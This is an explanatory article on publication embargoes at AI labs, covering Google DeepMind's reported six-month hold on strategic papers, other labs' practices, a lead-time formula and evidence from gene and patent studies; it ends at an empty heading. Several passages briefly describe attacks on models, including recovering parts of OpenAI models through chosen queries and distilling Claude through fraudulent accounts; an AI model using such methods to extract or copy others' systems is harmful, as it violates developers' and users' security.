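# Publication embargoes at AI labs and their effects on safety disclosure, market concentration and researcher mobility

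## What is a publication embargo, and which AI labs use one?

A publication embargo is a company rule that makes researchers wait a set time before publishing a finished paper. The best-known example in artificial intelligence comes from Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for six months. A strategic paper is one that a lab judges useful to its competitors.

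Other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also restrict what their researchers publish, though mostly without a fixed waiting period. Meta added a layer of review in 2025. Anthropic publishes its safety research but says little about how it makes its models more capable. OpenAI's long reports on its models leave out how it built them. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, has published its methods in some detail. Until about 2023, large AI companies routinely made their results public.

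### Why companies published at all

AI research developed as an academic field, and companies that wanted to hire its researchers had to adopt its practices. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, describes these practices, drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Researchers write short papers, typically around eight pages, and submit them to a few international conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, where other researchers review them. Nobody owns the ideas in a published paper, and its authors can demand little more than a citation. They can also apply for a patent, as company labs sometimes do, but this is not widespread. The field also expects authors to post their code, and often the trained model, so that others can check the result and build on it.

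AI researchers' careers depend on publishing. Job advertisements often ask for first-author papers at the big conferences, and company labs sometimes consider publications in promotion decisions. A company that forbids publishing is therefore asking recruits to give up the record their next employer will judge them on. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI hiring, counts publication among DeepMind's most important attractions for research-minded staff.

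Labs could also gain from exchanging results. In the interview *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, recalled a time when only a few dozen people were working on AI properly and they all knew each other. A lab that shared a result with such a small group could expect to get results back.

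Google was publishing its research before the current wave of AI. In 2004 two of its engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, explained at a computer science symposium in San Francisco how the company split one giant calculation across thousands of machines, a technique central to its business. Dean later led Google's AI research and ran the department like a university. His researchers published nearly 500 studies from 2019 on, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

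*Attention Is All You Need*, which eight Google researchers published in 2017, is often cited as an example of what a lab can lose by publishing openly. It introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks. Earlier language models mostly read a text one word after another. A transformer lets every word in a passage draw on every other word at once, so a computer can do much of the work in parallel and learn from far more text. Google used the design for BERT, a language model that it built into its search engine in 2019, and OpenAI used it for the GPT models, whose "T" stands for transformer (Márquez, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red".

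Google's experience with the transformer supports withholding research less well than people tend to assume. Google had the transformer first but was slow to make a product of it. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's Zoubin Ghahramani told an interviewer that it would be irresponsible to let people generate material in bulk without controls, and that the company would not yet do so (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). Part of Google's loss therefore came from its own caution about products, and keeping the transformer paper secret for longer would not have changed that.

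### The retreat from openness, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI was the first prominent lab to hold something back, and its stated reason was safety. In February 2019 it published a paper on GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories, but released only the smallest version of the model because it worried about misuse, especially fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. Since the paper was public, outsiders could try to rebuild the model, and Shevlane describes how an undergraduate did so. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI again published a paper but kept the model on its own computers, where researchers and developers could use it through an online interface.

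OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing over time, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, included pages of test scores and a long account of risks, but omitted the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety as reasons for the omissions.

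In February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, Google's Jeff Dean told his staff that they had to hold off sharing their work with the outside world.

Google's internal review was older than that, and it did not always concern competitors. In 2020 managers asked Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, to withdraw a paper that questioned the ethics of a kind of language software Google had helped develop. She then left the company, in what Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021) called an "ouster". The paper would have been of little use to a rival, but it would have embarrassed Google.

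### Five practices that people confuse

These episodes differ in what the public eventually receives, though journalists tend to treat them all as examples of AI labs becoming secretive.

| Practice | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay (a publication embargo) | The paper, after a set time | Google DeepMind's six-month hold |
| Outright refusal | Nothing | Google's request that Gebru withdraw her paper |
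| Omission of methods | A report without the recipe | OpenAI's GPT-4 report |
| Coordinated disclosure | The flaw, once its maker has had time to fix it or a deadline has passed | A researcher who finds a security hole and tells the vendor first |
| Withholding the model | The ideas, without the trained system | OpenAI's early handling of GPT-2 |

Outsiders can't tell a delayed paper from a refused one until the delay ends. A delay can also end with the paper never being published, since an author who has waited half a year in a fast-moving field may decide it is no longer worth submitting. Omitting details from a published paper is harder to notice, because the lab still releases a document, which may run to a hundred pages. That document may satisfy a reader who wants to know how the model scored on a test of medical knowledge, but it gives a competitor little help in copying the model.

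An embargo on a strategic paper protects the lab's lead time, the period in which it can use an innovation before its rivals have it. A lab can defend the embargo by pointing to coordinated disclosure, which also delays publication. In coordinated disclosure, though, a researcher tells a software maker about a flaw and publishes after the repair in order to protect the product's users from attackers.

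A lab can withhold a model and still publish every idea behind it, or release a model without publishing the research. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports that in 2026 Anthropic limited the full version of its Mythos model to a group of trusted partners, because the model was so good at finding security holes in widely used software. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but said rather little about how it had trained them.

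### Google DeepMind's rules

The Financial Times relied on seven unnamed current and former research scientists at DeepMind. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the core of the account, which is that the lab had made it harder to publish by introducing tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Two people with knowledge of the matter said authors often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Strategic papers on generative AI then faced a six-month embargo.

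The summaries differ on whether the embargo lasts six months or up to six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, another summary of the same article, says papers wait "up to" six months. If that is a maximum, a paper might come out after two months, whereas a fixed term would delay every strategic paper for the full six, even one that turns out to be harmless.

Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share papers that reveal innovations competitors could exploit or that make Gemini look bad beside a rival's model. ITdaily adds that the lab refused to publish some papers at all, including some with sensitive information about Gemini, and the Financial Times also heard of a blocked paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT. The seven scientists were therefore describing refusals as well as delays, although "the six-month embargo" has become the shorthand for both.

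Delay benefits the company differently for the two kinds of paper. With a technical innovation, Google uses it for half a year and then takes credit for publishing it. With an unflattering comparison, such as a finding that Gemini does worse than GPT-4, delay protects the lab's reputation rather than a technical lead. Six months later, both companies may have newer models on sale, making the finding out of date and less awkward to publish.

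One current researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". This is one person's guess, but that person works under the rules.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, made a similar guess about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. She told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine the lab releasing projects of that importance so readily under the new regime (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The reported embargo covers generative AI, so it probably wouldn't apply to AlphaFold. The tougher vetting may cover more research than the embargo does, but nobody outside the lab seems to know how much more.

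#### The company's reply

DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider research community. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the company's case as a need to balance advancing research against strategic and competitive interests. In *Shifting Tides*, a personal blog post on joshuaberkowitz.us, the company's side argues at greater length that the rules help researchers learn early which work they can publish, so they do not waste months on the rest. It adds that DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year and follows a disclosure policy for security flaws that gives companies time to fix them.

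None of this contradicts the six-month hold. The point about early clarity is fair, since an author is better off hearing "no" at the start of a project than at the end. The figure of hundreds of papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepMind also does research on weather, proteins, robots and mathematics, and it could publish hundreds of papers a year on those subjects while releasing almost nothing about how it trains Gemini. Judging the embargo would require knowing how many generative-AI papers staff finished and how many came out, and the company has given neither number.

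#### How good the evidence is

Nearly every account of DeepMind's rules is based on that one newspaper article, so the number of accounts doesn't make its claims more reliable. Some of the article's sources were former employees who may have left unhappy.

The one independent witness who gave his name is Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems and left DeepMind in March 2025, a few weeks before the article appeared. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably more difficult over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed the lab's leadership and praised his colleagues and direct managers. He thinks security research should be open by default, and he chose not to make the details of his complaints public. His account confirms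 that approvals became tougher but does not address the six-month embargo.

In January 2026 Hassabis told Albergotti that under so much commercial pressure some things "can’t be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. He was talking about the industry and did not mention any rule at his own lab.

DeepMind, then, publishes less freely than it used to, and competition is a main reason. The six-month figure for the embargo comes from unnamed sources, whom the company has not contradicted. It is not publicly known whether the six months begin at the first draft or at approval, who decides that a paper is strategic, or whether an author can appeal. It is also unclear whether papers are released automatically when the time is up or need a second review. Automatic release would make the embargo much milder.

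#### Have the rules changed since?

There is no public sign that DeepMind has revised the tighter publication rules of 2025. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of the lab to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dean left Google at the same time. A Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). That autonomy could include deciding what to publish, but the spokesperson did not say so. Later that month Nolan described the 2025 rules again in connection with researchers who had left, and reported no changes to them.

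The new structure could lead DeepMind to publish either less or more. Some engineers at the lab told Nolan that it draws DeepMind closer to Google's commercial side, which would favour more caution about papers. But Gemini had by then fallen behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a lab that is behind has more reason to publish because it has fewer secrets worth keeping and needs recruits more.

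### What the other labs do

No frontier lab appears to have published its full rules on who may publish what, so a comparison has to rely on leaks, accounts from former employees, and what each company releases.

Meta's case resembles DeepMind's most closely. Its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had long let its members share their work freely. In 2025 Meta began to require an additional review before FAIR published anything, two people told The Information. Six people said that some members saw this as a new limit on their freedom. Meta was pressing FAIR to contribute to its products and spend less time on outside sharing, which can help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab in 2013, was bothered enough to talk to colleagues that September about stepping down as its chief scientist. The publication rule may have been only part of his reason. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly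 clashed with the company over new publication rules* also mentions Meta's choice of another researcher, Shengjia Zhao, as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group. FAIR's review can delay or stop a paper, but it is not strictly an embargo, and nobody has reported a fixed waiting time at Meta.

Anthropic decides what to publish by subject. The company said in 2023 that it publishes safety research but generally does not publish work meant to make models more capable, because it does not want to speed up the whole field. Carlini, who moved there from DeepMind, reached the same understanding after more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff. The people he met regarded training the best models as product work and did not publish it. They thought safety should not be a competitive advantage and treated it as research to share. He wrote this before starting the job and admitted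 that he had received special assurances that another recruit might not get. This kind of rule can also be hard to apply. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so somebody at the company has to decide whether it counts as safety or capabilities work.

Under DeepMind's embargo, a researcher with a strategic paper can expect, at least in principle, to publish it within the year, whereas under Anthropic's rule an equivalent paper on training methods would have no publication date. An outsider who wants to know how the best models work might well prefer the embargo, despite the criticism it has drawn.

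OpenAI has broadly kept to the pattern of the GPT-4 report. When it releases a major model, it publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, but says little about how the model was built. It also publishes separate studies, including some on safety. It is not publicly known whether its researchers face a waiting period before publishing. OpenAI may have less need for a waiting period, since a company that leaves out its methods can release a report on the day of the launch.

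The Chinese labs are the main exception, and DeepSeek is the clearest case. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek disclosed the number of parameters (671 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or word pieces) and the computing time (about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips), and explained the engineering that kept the cost down. A month later it described how it had trained R1, a model that reasons step by step. Anyone could download both models, but DeepSeek did not release the training data. It probably published for the same reasons Google did in 2017, to attract recruits and build its reputation at a time when it had less of a lead to lose.

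## How much of a lead does a six-month delay give a lab?

A six-month embargo gives a lab less than six months of extra lead, because a rival may arrive at the same idea before the paper comes out. Under simple assumptions, the gain is between two and a half and five months. The value of those months depends largely on whether the lab can turn the idea into a product in time.

### Why firms rank lead time and secrecy above patents

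A firm with a head start can sign up customers before anyone else has a comparable product, and work on the second version while rivals copy the first. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) pointed to studies showing that aircraft and semiconductor makers profited from new technology mainly through lead time and the experience they gained by producing early. A patent instead gives the inventor a temporary legal monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works.

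In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed managers of American manufacturers' research labs for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) and received replies from 1,478 labs. Managers estimated the share of their innovations from the previous three years for which each method of protection had effectively protected the firm's advantage.

| Method of protection | New products | New production processes |
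|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Manufacturing strength | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| Sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |

Managers who decided not to patent an invention most often said that rivals could legally design around the patent. For 24%, the main reason was how much the application would disclose. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" A research paper discloses at least as much as a patent application, without giving the firm a monopoly in return.

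A training method is more like a production process than a product, because customers use the finished model and never see the training. Managers rated secrecy well above lead time for protecting processes, which outsiders can't easily inspect. By that analogy, a lab would do better to leave the method out of its paper, as OpenAI does, than to publish it six months late.

The analogy is limited because the survey included no firms training language models, and its percentages count trivial and highly profitable innovations equally. The answers can also change quickly. When Levin and colleagues ran a similar survey in 1983, secrecy did not rank first or second for new products in any of the 33 industries that appear in both surveys. By 1994 it did in 24 of them. One executive told Cohen and colleagues that "One advantage of secrecy is it is cheap", but they could not explain the change.

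They also found that lead time tended to be effective in the same industries as strong manufacturing and sales. A head start is worth more to a firm that can get a product to customers quickly. Google didn't do this with the transformer, because it was slow to build a chatbot. The same delay is probably worth more to Google now that it sells Gemini.

Rivals' use of a firm's research also seems to affect how much research the firm does. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) matched 800,000 company publications from 1980 to 2015 with the patents that cited them. Firms produced more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when rivals' inventions did. In 1990, a company's research was about as likely to be cited in its own patents as in a rival's, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. By 2015,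 it was twice as likely to be cited in a rival's.

This gives the labs a reasonable argument for embargoes, because a company that can delay a paper may fund research it would otherwise drop. But the study uses only published papers, so it can't easily distinguish a firm that stopped researching from one that kept researching and stopped publishing. It therefore can't show whether allowing delay leads firms to do more research or only changes what they publish.

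In a November 2026 case, Anthropic's concern about spillovers extended to a report by METR, an outside evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential material could help other developers move faster.

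### How fast rivals find out anyway

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms in 1985 to see how quickly industrial secrets leaked. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Studies of citations give much longer times. The most common lag before one firm cites another's scientific paper averages 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology (*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*). Mansfield's firms estimated when a rival knew something, whereas a citation appears only after the rival has built on it and written up the result. Mansfield's measure is more relevant to an embargo, but it comes from an economy without preprints or chatbots, and AI researchers probably learn of each other's work faster.

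### A worked example

Secrecy fails when a second firm makes the same discovery. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) treats this possibility as a reason to patent. It also limits the lead a lab can gain from an embargo. The calculation below is illustrative and uses assumed inputs.

Suppose a lab finishes a paper today. If it publishes at once, its rivals have the idea today. If it waits E months, they get the idea when the paper appears or when they find it themselves, whichever comes first. Suppose also that rivals are equally likely to find it in any month, so that the time they need follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m months. The chance that they still lack the idea after t months is then e^(−t/m). Summing that chance over the whole embargo, from t = 0 to t = E, gives the average lead that the embargo adds:

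m(1 − e^(−E/m))

| Average time rivals need (m) | Chance they find it within six months | Lead from a 6-month embargo | Lead from a 12-month embargo | Lead from never publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 86% | 2.6 months | 2.9 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 63% | 3.8 months | 5.2 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 39% | 4.7 months | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 22% | 5.3 months | 9.4 months | 24 months |

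If rivals are three months from the same result, a six-month embargo gains the lab 2.6 months. Never publishing would gain it only about twelve more days, and the lab would lose the credit for the work. If rivals are two years away, the embargo gains less than a quarter of the lead that never publishing would. A purely commercial lab would therefore publish its more obvious ideas after a short wait and withhold the surprising ones, which outsiders would most like to read.

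The formula leans on several assumptions:

- Rivals are no likelier to succeed in the sixth month than in the first. In practice they gather clues as they go, and early success is rarer. For the same average, the formula then understates the gain. If rivals always took exactly 12 months, the embargo would add the full six.
- The lead ends when the first rival has the idea. Four rivals working independently, each needing 12 months on average, would produce a first discovery after three. The lab would still be ahead of the other three.
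- A rival that reads the paper can use the idea as soon as one that found it alone. Papers leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing the work, so a reader may need extra months. In that case publishing costs the lab less than the formula implies, and the embargo adds less too.
- Nothing the lab does in the meantime helps its rivals. This fails as soon as the lab sells a product that uses the idea.

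If rivals would otherwise take about a year on average to learn of an idea, as Mansfield's figure suggests, a six-month delay would give a lab a lead of 4.7 months. The average is probably shorter in AI, at least for ideas that several labs are working on.

### How far the field moves in six months

AI models can improve a lot in a few months. METR tracks this progress by a model's time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take an expert two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, six months brings about 1.67 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about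 3.2. If the best model can handle an eight-hour task today, the best model six months from now should manage one of about 25 hours.

A lab would gain a factor of 3.2 if its competitors made no progress for six months. Embargoing one paper doesn't necessarily give it that lead, because horizons lengthen through more computing power, better data and many ideas, and a rival without the paper still has the rest. How much of a model's performance comes from secret methods is a separate question. Fast progress can even reduce the value of an embargo, since a trick that improved one model may not help its successor.

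The doubling time looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That margin around 3.6 months would put the six-month factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

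What a doubling means is less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold jumps, so equal multiples of task length do not represent equal progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts implied. Naam inferred the estimates from a different capability score, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Still, a lab that expects its rivals' useful work to triple in six months is probably expecting too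 much.

### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

OpenAI's o1, previewed on 12 September 2024, is a real case to compare with the formula. OpenAI said in its launch post that o1 had learned to reason at length before answering through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and that it did better with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

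OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released the full model, R1, with a paper on how it had trained it. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December. If OpenAI had written a paper on its method and embargoed it for six months from the preview's launch, the paper would have come out on 12 March, seven weeks after DeepSeek's.

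If 4.3 months were the average time that rivals need, the formula would give a six-month embargo a value of about 3.2 months. But one case can't establish an average, and this one is famous because the imitation was so quick. Secrets that rivals took three years to work out, or never did, don't get the same attention. DeepSeek also had a head start because it had already described the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1 in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a comparable model on the same day as R1, which suggests that several labs were already close.

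The choice of starting date matters even more. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, and the following July on its continuation under the name Strawberry, which became o1. OpenAI's lead over R1 was about 14 months if counted from the first report. Most of that lead came before the launch, when rivals had only rumours. From the launch they learned that the approach worked and roughly what it consisted of, which may have been the most valuable thing they could have learned from a paper. An embargo on a method therefore protects much less once the resulting model is on sale.

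### Other ways the secret gets out

Customers can see that a model pauses to reason, measure how fast it writes and infer from its price what it costs to run. Sometimes they can learn more than the maker intended. In 2024 Carlini, then at DeepMind, and colleagues sent carefully chosen queries to two of OpenAI's older models and recovered the exact width and entire final layer of each for less than $20. OpenAI changed its interface after they reported the problem. The attack revealed much less than someone would need to reproduce the models.

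A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. This copies much of what the better model can do without revealing how the lab achieved it, so withholding a paper doesn't prevent it. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek later wrote in Nature that it had not deliberately trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but that web pages in its training data contained many of them. If those answers helped, the 130 days partly reflect copying and are a weaker measure of how long it takes to rediscover a method.

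In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These claims come from a competitor that says it was harmed, but if they are right, a rival can begin copying a new model's abilities within a day of its release, whether or not the lab delays the paper.

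Information can also leak from a lab, apart from the know-how that staff take with them when they change jobs. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. He had copied the files to a personal account while working there. Such material would probably never have appeared in a paper, so no publication rule could have protected it.

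## What does the delay cost researchers outside the lab?

An embargo delays outside researchers because they can't build on a result until they can read it. Some will spend months solving a problem the lab has already solved, and mistakes in the paper tend to last longer when fewer people can look for them. Nobody appears to have measured these effects for AI embargoes. The best evidence comes from studies of genes and patents, where temporary restrictions reduced follow-on work, which did not always recover after the restrictions ended.

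### How one delay holds up later work

Suppose a research group needs six months to turn a paper into a new paper of its own. If a lab publishes at once, the first follow-up appears after six months, the second after 12 and the third after 18. If the lab holds its paper for six months and everyone else publishes immediately, each follow-up arrives six months late, but the field still moves at its old pace. If every group in the chain holds its paper for six months, each step takes a year and the third follow-up appears after 42 months. One lab's embargo is therefore fairly mild, but if every group had one, research that passes between groups would move at half speed. The lab's own staff can build on the paper the day they finish it.

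Outsiders who find the idea themselves wait less than the full six months, but they repeat work the lab has already done. A university group with far less computing power will probably wait longest. If it would need about two years to find the idea, its average wait would be 5.3 months, by the formula in the previous section.

### Does research catch up after the restriction ends?

Around 2000, two groups were racing to sequence human genes, which means reading the order of their chemical units. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its results online for anyone to use. Celera, a private company, released a draft genome in 2001 but charged for access. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced at that point.

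Celera's hold on a gene ended in 2002 or 2003, when the public project sequenced it too. Until then, anyone could view the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. Companies had to negotiate a licence for any product, and pharmaceutical firms reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access.

From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affects traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. These gaps overstate the harm, because the public project sequenced genes of known medical value first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after they became free, and compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002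 with the 635 that it sequenced in 2003. Williams estimated the overall loss of research and products at about 20 to 30%.

The comparison between genes freed in 2002 and those freed in 2003 is the most useful for thinking about embargoes. How often scientists had written about a gene before 2001 did not predict which year it became free, so the two groups were probably similar at the start. Once both groups were free, scientists published new papers about them at about the same rate. But fewer of the genes freed in 2003 had a known link to a trait, and that group had still not caught up in 2009, when the data end. This pattern fits the idea that one extra year of restriction permanently set research back by a year. If the loss is proportional, a six-month embargo would leave follow-on work permanently six months behind.

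Williams acknowledges that some of the missing research may have moved to other genes. If so, the harm would be that scientists worked on their second choice. Similarly, AI researchers who can't read a DeepMind paper can work on one of DeepSeek's open models.

The American government imposed a much harsher restriction during the Second World War. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied the roughly 11,200 patent office orders that forbade inventors to disclose work on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, so an order from 1940 could last five years and one from 1945 only months. Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time, which Gross attributes to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. The technology-policy think tank ITIF, summarising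 an earlier version of the study in its *Fact of the Week* (2019), reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940.

Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. An AI embargo probably wouldn't drive a lab out of a field, because the lab chooses the embargo and keeps using the idea. The wartime firms didn't choose their secrecy orders, and Gross's case study of the chemical company Du Pont suggests that the orders kept some inventions off the market.

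### Duplicated effort

Before November 2000, the American patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A new law then made it publish most applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the rule, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

To test the law's effect, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003 with applications for the same inventions in Europe, where the patent office had published at 18 months since 1977. The law brought publication forward by about two years according to their working paper, and by about a year and a half according to the journal version (Hegde and colleagues, 2023).

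After the change, American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, and the wait for those citations fell by 25 to 29%. Very similar patents came to overlap less, while more distantly related ones came to overlap more. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less duplicated research, since inventors who could see a rival's application could borrow from it instead of repeating it. The evidence is indirect because it comes from patents rather than records of the research itself, but the three changes are consistent with one another. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, also found that biomedical licensing deals came about ten months sooner under the same law.

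The Nobel laureates' fear does not seem to have come true. Firms for which the law sped up publication by about 16 months more than average raised their research spending by 4%. This seems to conflict with Arora and colleagues' finding that firms do less research when rivals use it. Patent protection is the most likely explanation. An inventor whose application becomes public can still claim royalties from imitators once the office grants the patent, whereas a lab that publishes a training method usually can't. A lab that had to publish sooner might therefore cut its research, even though these firms expanded theirs.

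Ending embargoes would do little to stop outsiders from repeating experiments that have already failed, because patents and papers mostly report things that worked. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no Facebook paper on a measure that had failed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had succeeded at its first attempt or its tenth. AI labs presumably have many failed training runs that outsiders will never hear about.

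Repeated work isn't all waste, though. When two labs reach the same result independently, each gives outsiders some reason to believe the other.

### How close these cases come to an AI embargo

| | Celera's genes | US patent applications before the change | Wartime secrecy orders | AI paper under a six-month embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of restriction | Up to two years | About 3.5 years on average | Up to about five years | Six months |
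| Could outsiders read the work? | Yes | Not from the US office | No | No |
| Could the owner use it meanwhile? | Yes | Yes | Internally or for the government | Yes |
| Legal protection afterwards | Usually none | A patent | A patent | Usually none |

Celera's restriction on its gene data is the nearest match to an AI lab's embargo in duration, but it was weaker in one way because everyone could see the data. Everyone also knew that the genes would be free by 2003. Venter said of the drug companies that paid anyway, "They didn't want to wait for it". Outsiders don't know which papers an AI lab is holding or when they will appear, so they can't plan around the delay or pay to end it.

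An AI embargo may still do less damage per paper. A company developing a test for a disease needs the particular gene involved, while an AI researcher who lacks one training method can often get a similar improvement from another. The 20 to 30% loss suggests that short restrictions can have lasting effects, but it is a weaker guide to how large those effects would be in AI.

### Errors and missing details

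Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes. Among retracted papers on COVID-19, the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and 139 days for journal papers, according to Science Chronicle (2025). Both kinds were free to read from the start, so the gap may reflect how slowly journals retract papers more than how slowly readers find errors. A six-month embargo is longer than either period, and during it only the lab's own staff can notice an error. They may be very good at finding errors, but they have already missed this one once.

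Published AI papers have become much more likely to come with the code and data that readers need to check their results. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that offered both code and data rose from 11% to 64%.

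They estimate that the share of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They did not rerun the experiments. They took success rates from an earlier study, in which other researchers had reproduced 86% of papers with code and data and 33% of papers with data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers offered both and another 27% offered only data, which gives:

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

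The two success rates come from just seven and 15 papers, so the upward trend is more reliable than the 64%.

The figures leave out every paper that a company delayed past 2024 or never published. The share of papers with at least one industry author has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, while published industry papers have become better documented. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mostly work that no longer gives them an edge. If so, the published literature is becoming easier to reproduce but covers less of what the labs know. However, the fall began before DeepMind's 2025 rules. It could also partly reflect growth in papers from outside industry, since the conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014.

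### Public results from a private model

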